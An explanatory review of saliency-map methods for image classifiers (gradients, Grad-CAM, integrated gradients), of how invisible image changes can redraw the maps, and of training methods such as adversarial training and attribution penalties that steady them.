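# Limits of saliency methods for explaining neural networks: what regularised attributions fail to fix

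## What a saliency map shows and what people expect of it

A saliency map assigns each pixel or region of an input image a score for its supposed importance to one prediction of a neural network. It is usually a heatmap laid over the image, with high scores in bright colours. Together, the scores form an attribution, a term that also applies to scores for other inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the atoms of a molecule. Researchers turned to saliency maps because nobody can tell from the millions of weights in a large network why it gave a photograph a particular label.

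Saliency maps can change a great deal when the image changes too little for a person to notice. Several training methods now make the maps steadier, but whether a steadier map also explains the network better depends on how people compute it and what they want from it.

### From an image to a prediction

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each class the network can choose between. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 input numbers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew saliency maps from a network with 1,000 classes, which produced 1,000 logits for each photograph.

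A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all the classes. If three classes have logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the dog logit then falls to −5, the probability of cat rises to 95%, although the cat and fox logits have not changed. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used it for their saliency maps.

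The last ingredient is the gradient, a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if one input number grew by a tiny amount and all the others stayed fixed. If the logit were a weighted sum of the inputs, the slopes would be the weights, the same for every image. A deep network is not a weighted sum, because it has ReLUs (rectified linear units) between its layers. These compute $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The slopes therefore differ from image to image, but very close to any one image a weighted sum still approximates the logit, with the gradient as its weights. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input.

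### Maps from slopes at the image

The vanilla gradient uses those slopes directly as the attribution:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

To draw the gradient as a map, Simonyan and colleagues kept its largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. A pixel is bright in the map if a small change to it in the image would change the logit a lot. They expected bright pixels to lie on the object, which is plausible, but the formula doesn't require it.

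Vanilla gradient maps tend to look grainy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with changes to the image too small for a person to see. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the result, and noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best. They judged this by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. A SmoothGrad map describes a small neighbourhood of images rather than the single image that a vanilla gradient map describes.

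Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. An ordinary gradient stops at every ReLU whose input was negative, because that unit was switched off. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also stopped every negative backward signal, which removes the influence of units that push the chosen output down. The resulting maps are much crisper, but they are no longer gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, so their scores are not rates of change.

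Grad-CAM works deeper in the network and gives a coarser picture. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first gave each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average slope of the logit $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of that map:

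$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then added up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which the ReLU changes to 0. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method produces one map for "tiger cat" that covers the cat and another for "boxer" that covers the dog.

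The Grad-CAM grid is often only 14 by 14 cells. When it is stretched over a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to photographs of hand signs, where a grid this coarse can mark the hand but can't separate the fingers.

### One input, two answers

A slope at the image can miss a feature that has already done its work. If a network is certain of "cat" once it has registered one ear, a slightly clearer ear adds nothing, and the slope there is close to zero. The name for this is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with it by comparing the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images they used an all-black picture. Their method, integrated gradients,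 gives input number $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output under study. In words: move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the slope along the way, and multiply by the distance moved. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that sum and take more steps if it is off.

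Their own example of saturation has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Below $x = 1$ this function rises with slope 1. From $x = 1$ onwards the maximum is 0, so $f$ stays flat at 1. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0. The input lies on the flat part, where the gradient is 0, so the vanilla gradient gives $x$ no importance. For integrated gradients, the points on the path are $2\alpha$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path, where $2\alpha < 1$, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so the score is 1. This equals $f(2) - f(0) = 1 - 0$, so completeness holds.

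The gradient therefore gives the only input a score of 0, while integrated gradients attributes the entire output to it. Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects. Moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output unchanged, while moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues still count the 0 against the gradient, because they hold that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. A heatmap looks the same whichever effect it shows. The integrated gradients score also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 1 instead of 0, the output is constant along the whole path and integrated gradients also gives 0.

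Methods can disagree in this way even without a flat stretch. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is always the smaller input along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages what each adds, which assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. They had turned to axioms because, in every experiment they could think of, an odd-looking map might come from the network, the method or the way the test altered the images.

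### Four things people ask of a map

With no correct map to compare against, people judge maps by what they want from them, and they want at least four things.

Stability means that an attribution changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Localisation is how much of the map falls inside a region that people have marked as relevant, such as a tumour that a radiologist has outlined. A common measure is the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of the map lands inside the marked region. The names for these properties vary, and *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses "continuity" for stability and "coherence" for agreement with marked regions.

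Faithfulness is how well the attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, gives a strict version in which the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. A faithful map reflects what the model relies on even where the model is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with what a human would do given the same input. This contrast separates faithfulness from localisation. Researchers mostly test faithfulness by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes.

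People also expect a saliency map to help them with a task, and only an experiment with people can test whether it does. Selvaraju and colleagues had 54 online workers compare maps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, using only images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured the more accurate network, the workers averaged 1.27 with a combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation alone. The experiment covered only one task and one pair of networks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter, though some of that gain may come from seeing the same scans a second time.

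Selvaraju and colleagues also noticed a tension between the last two demands, because a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which no one could read.

In principle, all four can differ completely. For example, a photograph might show a horse in a meadow, with a fence on the left, a water trough on the right and a fawn lying in the long grass. A classifier outputs "horse", and people have outlined the horse as the relevant region. Suppose the logit for "horse" depends only on the fence when the photograph is below a certain brightness, and only on the trough when it is above that level. The two count equally, so the prediction is "horse" either way, and this photograph's brightness is almost exactly at the threshold. The person looking at the map is a farmer who wants to know, before mowing, whether an animal is hiding in the grass.

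A saliency map can be stable, well localised, faithful to the network or useful to its reader without having any of the other three properties. A map that marks the same patch of empty sky in every image is perfectly stable but has none of the others. A map that marks a single speck on the horse's flank, in a new spot for each nearly identical copy of the photograph, is only well localised. A map that marks the fence, then switches to the trough when the picture brightens imperceptibly, is faithful because what the network depends on changes in the same way, but it is unstable, misses the horse and doesn't help the farmer. A map that scatters dots around the fawn, differently each time, helps the farmer find the fawn, even though it is unstable, doesn't mark the horse and misrepresents what the network depends on.

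The faithful map in this meadow is unstable because the network is unstable. Smoothing only the map would make it less faithful, but changing how the network is trained could remove the switch.

A saliency map can be stable and score well on localisation without being faithful to the network. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video, includes as a control a fixed map of the centre of the frame, which does not depend on the clip, the network or the class. This map is perfectly stable, but it could be faithful only by chance. It still reached substantial localisation scores on 300 clips with 4,645 annotated frames, because the hands and objects that people had marked tend to be near the middle.

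### Where people use saliency maps

Saliency maps are used mainly in medical imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review from 2026, found 305 studies that explained a model after training it, and 163 of them used visual maps such as Grad-CAM. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies that looked at explanations from the clinician's side and found that 37 of them (72.5%) used heatmaps or similar attributions. In pathology research, maps highlight cell nuclei and tumour regions on tissue slides, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026). However, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. Examples outside medicine include the sign-language recogniser and networks that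 sort radio galaxies by shape, on which astronomers tried about eight methods in *A benchmark analysis of saliency-based explainable deep learning methods* (2025).

The most detailed count of what researchers check about saliency maps comes from dentistry. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, in which Grad-CAM made up 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. In 56 of the studies, researchers checked in some way whether the map fell on plausible anatomy, mostly by eye; six made a formal comparison with marked regions. Three studies assessed usability, one measured clinicians' trust, and none tested faithfulness.

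## How robustness training steadies a saliency map

### Invisible changes that redraw the map

A radiologist who checks a saliency map by eye assumes that an almost identical scan would have produced an almost identical map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that this assumption can fail badly for standard models. They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, all of which a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. For each photograph $x$ they searched for an alteration $\delta$ that would change the attribution $I$ as much as possible:

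$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

Here $D$ measures how much two attributions differ, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any input value. In the main examples $\epsilon$ is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. The search took 300 small steps, each in a direction that increased $D$.

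The attacks used three versions of $D$. The first lowered the scores of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, the second pushed the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its starting point, and the third shifted importance to a region the attacker chose. In the map for a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the bright area to a cloud above the truck, while the network still predicted "trailer truck". The attacks worked on the vanilla gradient and on DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the layers relative to a baseline. They also worked on integrated gradients, though less easily.

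When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 8 at every pixel, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This random noise mostly reshuffled pixels within the highlighted area and left the map's overall shape alone, whereas the attacks moved the highlighted area itself. Top-$k$ overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top $k$, became a standard measure of stability in later work, but it can overstate how different two maps look.

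Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced maps of their own choosing. For each of six attribution methods they altered 100 photographs, each time taking the target map $h^t$ from a second, randomly chosen photograph. They adjusted the altered image $x_{adv}$ to minimise

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

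where $h$ is the attribution, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output still. A photograph of a dog ended up with the map of a cat, and in another example the map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". Every altered photograph kept its predicted class, and the output vector typically moved by about a thousandth. The main experiments used one network, VGG-16, but the attack also worked on three other architectures.

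Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps in such a pair can be correct. The instability comes from the network, as in the meadow example.

### Why a tiny change is enough

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work out the cause for a network with a single layer and a single output:

$$f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$$

The product $w \cdot x$ multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, and $H$ is a smooth activation function. By the chain rule, the vanilla gradient is

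$$\nabla f(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

Let $x'$ be a slightly altered input, and write $s = w \cdot x$ and $s' = w \cdot x'$. Both gradients are multiples of $w$, so the length of their difference is

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)|\;\|w\|$$

The mean value theorem turns the difference between two slopes into a curvature. Somewhere between $s$ and $s'$ there is a point $\xi$ with

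$$H'(s') - H'(s) = H''(\xi)\,(s' - s)$$

The remaining difference is $s' - s = w \cdot (x' - x)$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most $\|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$. Putting the pieces together gives the bound:

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \max_z |H''(z)| \;\cdot\; \|w\|^2 \;\cdot\; \|x' - x\|$$

For a numerical example, let $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let the input move by 0.01. For $H$, take the softplus function, a ReLU with a rounded corner:

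$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper, and the largest value of $H''$ is $\beta/4$. With $\beta = 1$, the bound is 0.25 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.0625, so the gradient at the corner, which has length 2.5, can change by at most 2.5%. With $\beta = 100$, the bound is 25 × 25 × 0.01 = 6.25, which is too large to restrict the change, because no gradient of this network is longer than 5. If the input moves 0.01 in the direction of $w$ and crosses the corner midway, the gradient's length actually grows from 0.38 to 4.62.

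In a network this small, only the strength of the map can change. The gradient always points along $w$, so a heatmap rescaled to its brightest pixel would look the same before and after. Moving the map from one pixel to another takes a slightly richer function, such as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

which returns the larger of its two inputs. At (0.501, 0.500) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.500, 0.501) it is (0, 1). The output is 0.501 both times, yet all the importance has jumped from the first pixel to the second. With a softplus of $\beta = 1$ in place of the ReLU, both scores stay within 0.0003 of one half.

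Deep networks contain many such corners. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in a deep network's gradient by multiplying the Hessian, the table of the network's second derivatives, by $\delta$. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, in a deep softplus network, moving the image a distance $d$ along a surface of constant output changes the gradient's direction by at most $\beta C d$, where $C$ depends on the weights.

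The size of the input change also matters, and the same small change to every number adds up to a larger total in a larger image. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph changes by 0.01, the total change has length $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 3.9. For a 32 by 32 colour image, it is about 0.55. This is consistent with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that their attacks had less effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images, than on ImageNet.

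For integrated gradients, again with one layer and a baseline $u$, Bhusal and colleagues find

$$\Big(\max_z |H'(z)|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\max_z |H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\,\|x'-x\|$$

The first term remains even when the curvature is zero, because integrated gradients multiply each slope by the distance from the baseline, and that distance changes with the image. Low curvature is therefore enough to steady a vanilla gradient, but steadying integrated gradients also requires small slopes.

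### Smoothing the map or the network

The quickest remedy changes only how the map is computed. Dombrowski and colleagues compute it from a copy of the network in which softplus functions with $\beta$ around 1 replace the ReLUs, and they still use the original network for predictions. Lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. The method needs one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

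The drawback is that the map now describes the smoothed copy. In the two-pixel example, the smoothed function returns 1.19 instead of 0.501 and depends equally on both inputs, which the original never does when the inputs differ. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how much the copy can differ from the original by smoothing the activations of a trained ResNet-50. Its attributions then hardly changed under attack, but its accuracy on a ten-class task was 10%, the same as guessing. A larger $\beta$ would do less damage but also smooth less.

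Robustness training avoids this mismatch because the map and the prediction come from the same network.

### Adversarial training

The oldest of these methods was meant to protect predictions, and attributions do not appear in it. Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

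The loss $L$ measures how badly the network predicts the correct label $y$. For each training image, the inner maximisation looks for the alteration within the limit $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small uphill steps. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image.

This affects the gradient because, for very small $\epsilon$, the worst altered image has a loss of about $L(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$, where the norm adds up the absolute slopes at all the pixels. Training on that image therefore penalises steep slopes. With a larger $\epsilon$, it also penalises curvature, where slopes are gentle at the original image but steepen nearby.

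The protection of the map is still indirect. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, show that if the scores of an attribution $A$ add up to the output, then

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|A(x) - A(x')\|_1$$

A steady attribution therefore guarantees a steady output, but a steady output does not guarantee a steady attribution. If one pixel's attribution rises by 5 points and another's falls by 5, the map changes and the output stays the same. Adversarial training can even make attributions less steady. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the top-$k$ overlap after an attack on integrated gradients was 60% for Singh and colleagues' standard model and 40% for their adversarially trained one.

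Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it cut that accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%, while raising accuracy on attacked images from 4.8% to 54.3%.

### Penalties on the attribution itself

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put the attribution into the objective. Their first version, IG-NORM, minimises

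$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\epsilon)} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\|_1\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $N(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of images within the limit and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The integrated gradients here run from the original image to the altered one, and they divide up the change in the loss between the two. The penalty adds up the absolute values of these contributions, so +5 at one pixel and −5 at another count as 10.

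If the penalty is a plain sum instead, +5 and −5 cancel. Chen and colleagues show that with $\lambda = 1$ their method then becomes adversarial training, because by completeness the contributions add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$ and the objective reduces to $\max \ell(x')$. For a one-layer network, the plain sum and the absolute values give the same objective, so the absolute values can only help in deeper networks. The second version of the method, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the absolute values, with a separate weight, to the adversarial loss.

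To test the results, Chen and colleagues attacked the integrated gradients of correctly classified test images with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. They reported top-$k$ overlap ($k = 1000$ for the flower photographs and 100 for the other datasets) and Kendall's correlation, which compares the ranking of every pair of pixels before and after the attack. This correlation is 1 if the attack leaves the order unchanged and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

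| Dataset | Standard model | Adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 46.6%, 0.18 | 62.6%, 0.24 | 72.5%, 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 39.0%, 0.46 | 46.1%, 0.63 | 72.1%, 0.67 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 54.2%, 0.68 | 68.9%, 0.75 | 74.0%, 0.77 |
| Flower (photographs) | 8.1%, 0.50 | 55.9%, 0.78 | 66.3%, 0.80 |

*Top-k overlap and Kendall's correlation after an attack, from Chen and colleagues.*

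The penalty adds more to adversarial training on some datasets than on others. Adversarial training alone brought 48 of the 58 percentage points gained in overlap on the flower photographs, but only 7 of 33 on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy on unaltered flower photographs fell from 86.8% for the standard model to 82.4% with IG-SUM-NORM.

Chen and colleagues admit that they did not minimise their penalty well. When training with IG-NORM stopped on MNIST, the loss was around 1 while the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Minimising the penalty requires second derivatives, and training became very unstable as networks got deeper. The penalty also does not directly measure changes in the map that a user sees, which normally starts from a black baseline. The difference between two such maps has the same total as the contributions in the penalty, but the values at individual pixels may not match.

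Singh and colleagues took a different route, which they call spatial alignment. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's logit. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le \|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \|g(x) - x\| + \|\delta\|$$

If the gradient resembles the image at both points, and the two images resemble each other, then the two gradients must resemble each other too. Their penalty measures the distance $d$ between a gradient and the image as one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

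$$L_{attr} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^{y}, x) - d(g^{i^*}, x)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty falls when the gradient for the correct class $y$ becomes more like the image and the gradient for the strongest wrong class $i^*$ becomes less like it. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss and computes both on an image altered to make the penalty as large as possible.

On CIFAR-10 the top-$k$ overlap rose from 40% for the standard model to 69% with adversarial training and 93% with spatial alignment. Singh and colleagues also ran the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which steers the map towards a chosen target. Under this attack the adversarially trained model kept only 32% of its top pixels, against 71% with spatial alignment. On the flower photographs, however, adversarial training was slightly ahead, at 81% to 80%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues,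 because the networks and the standard models' scores differ.

The inequality is correct, but it does not measure what the network uses. Its right-hand side is smallest when the gradient is a copy of the photograph, which would explain nothing about the network. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) make the more practical objection that bright pixels have large values, so a gradient that resembles the image must give them large scores. If the object is darker than its surroundings, or a bright spot lies elsewhere in the picture, the penalty pulls the map away from the object.

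Sarkar and colleagues' own method has two penalties. One favours integrated gradients that concentrate on a few pixels for the correct class and spread evenly over the image for its strongest rival. The other penalises changes in the attribution. A change that strengthens a pixel's existing score is weighted more heavily where that score is already high, and a change that works against the score counts in full at every pixel. They report gains of about 3% to 9% over earlier methods on the same four datasets that Chen and colleagues used. They justify the first penalty by noting that objects are compact and usually fill a small part of the picture. If a network recognised grassland by its texture, an accurate map would spread importance widely, and this penalty would work against it.

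### A larger learning rate

All these penalties make training slower. Mehrpanah and colleagues get a similar effect from the learning rate, a setting every training run already has, which controls how much each step changes the weights. They call the method implicit curvature regularisation.

The idea starts from a fact about step sizes. Suppose that close to a minimum the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope is $\lambda\theta$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

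$$\theta - \eta\lambda\theta = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the weight never settles. Training can settle at curvatures up to 200 with a learning rate of 0.01, but only up to 20 with a rate of 0.1. Training close to this limit, at the "edge of stability", therefore favours flat minima.

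That is curvature with respect to the weights, but a saliency map depends on curvature with respect to the image. In the one-layer network $H(w \cdot x)$, the curvature is $H''\|x\|^2$ in the weights and $H''\|w\|^2$ in the input, so lowering $H''$ lowers both. A larger learning rate would not lower the input curvature if it also made the weights grow enough to offset the smaller $H''$. To rule this out, Mehrpanah and colleagues' proof for deep networks assumes that a ratio comparing the size of each layer's input with the size of its weights and slopes does not fall as the learning rate rises. It also assumes that training has nearly converged. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the ratio did rise with the learning rate, and the attributions became steadier well before convergence.

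The main experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and two architectures trained from scratch. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention. Sensitivity is the most an attack could change the vanilla gradient's direction, on a scale from 0 to 2. The gradient was that of the predicted class's log-probability instead of its logit.

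| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy, sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 |
| Smoother activations from the start | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty on the gradient | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 |

*Results on Imagenette, from Mehrpanah and colleagues.*

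For ResNet-50, the larger learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, which corresponds to a drop in the angle between the two gradients from about 36 degrees to about 6. The explicit penalty did about as well, but training took roughly four times as long. The transformer had much less room to improve. It also became unstable at high learning rates, so Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the learning rate of its final layer at a tenth of the rate for the other layers.

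The method's current sensitivity figures vary widely, by ±0.5 around the 0.61 and ±0.2 around the 0.10. The baseline used a deliberately cautious learning rate, and training stopped at a fixed loss, so a weak baseline may partly explain the rise in accuracy from 77% to 83%. Bhusal and colleagues' standard model reached 96.3% on the same dataset. Mehrpanah and colleagues have not yet tested the method on the full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers, and the gain often does not carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

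### Why the maps also look cleaner

Adversarially trained models produce saliency maps that are steadier and look sharper and less grainy. One explanation is that these models rely on features that people can see. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers another, based on the geometry of decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of images for which the model scores two classes equally, and its normal is the direction perpendicular to it.

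A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, and the gradient at every image is normal to that boundary. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image describes the network only within the small linear region containing that image. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in another region, the gradient can be normal to a plane that is not part of any real boundary near the image.

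Low curvature closes this gap. Suppose that within a certain distance of $x$ the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, and that the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within that distance. Then

$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $n$ is the boundary's normal at $x'$. This is the same kind of bound as before, with the boundary point in the role of the altered image. With more than two classes the true normal is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and Wang and colleagues use the gradient of a single logit at the boundary point in its place.

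Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The average distance between the two was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. Part of that drop may come from shorter gradients, since short vectors lie closer together whatever their directions. Wang and colleagues cannot have scaled the gradients to length 1 first, because two such vectors are never more than 2 apart. The maps also became more concentrated on the objects by one measure, as the share of the vanilla gradient's score inside the marked box around the object rose from 47% to 60%. A second measure, based on the area of overlap, stayed at 0.33. The account covers only gradient methods, not Grad-CAM.

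On this account, a clean map from a robust model approximates the direction in which the smallest change to the image would alter the prediction. This is more informative than the normal to a nonexistent boundary, but it doesn't identify everything the network relied on.

### What each objective rewards

| Training | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A low loss on the worst altered image within the limit |
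| IG-NORM | A low loss on the original image, and small contributions from every pixel to any change in the loss nearby |
| IG-SUM-NORM | A low loss on the worst altered image, and the same small contributions |
| Spatial alignment | A low loss on an altered image, and a gradient that resembles the image more for the correct class than for its strongest rival |
| Sarkar and colleagues' penalties | A concentrated map for the correct class, an even one for its rival, and little change where scores are high |
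| Larger learning rate | A low loss only; the step size rules out weights around which the loss curves sharply |

Any of these objectives might stop the classifier in the meadow example from switching between the fence and the water trough. But it could then rely on the fence at every brightness, with a low loss on all the altered images and a saliency map that never moves. None of the objectives includes the outline of the horse or a test of how the prediction changes when someone covers the fence.

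## Stability that does not carry over to other measures and models

Top-$k$ overlap and Kendall's correlation measure only how similar the saliency maps of two nearly identical images are. Bhusal and colleagues took several other measurements, and adversarial training improved most of them but made one worse.

They trained three versions of a classifier on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette: a standard model, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a block that blurs the feature maps. The scores are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. This makes the maps comparable but leaves out the images that the robust models got wrong. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% when blurring was added, so at least a third of the test images had to be excluded. Accuracy on attacked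 images rose from 1.6% to only 12.2%, or 13.5% with blurring. The loss of accuracy depends on the settings, since Mehrpanah and colleagues lost none on the same dataset when they trained against much smaller alterations.

### Sparser maps

A map is sparse if a few pixels hold most of the total score. The usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the absolute scores of the $d$ pixels from smallest to largest and call them $\phi_{(1)}, \dots, \phi_{(d)}$. Then

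$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where $\|\phi\|_1$ is the sum of all the absolute scores. Four pixels with equal scores give 0. Scores of 1, 1, 2 and 6 give 0.4, and a single nonzero score gives 0.75, the highest value possible with four pixels. For a full-sized image the highest value is just below 1.

Adversarial training raised the Gini index of the vanilla gradient from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette.

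Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, had found the same effect and explained it for a network with one layer. The worst alteration within the limit $\epsilon$ shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. A training step therefore changes a positive weight in proportion to $y x_i - \epsilon$, where $y$ is the label (1 or −1), instead of $y x_i$ as in ordinary training. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a weak feature has an average $y x_i$ of 0.05. Ordinary training tends to increase its weight, while adversarial training tends to shrink it. The weight of a strong feature with an average of 0.3 keeps growing under both.

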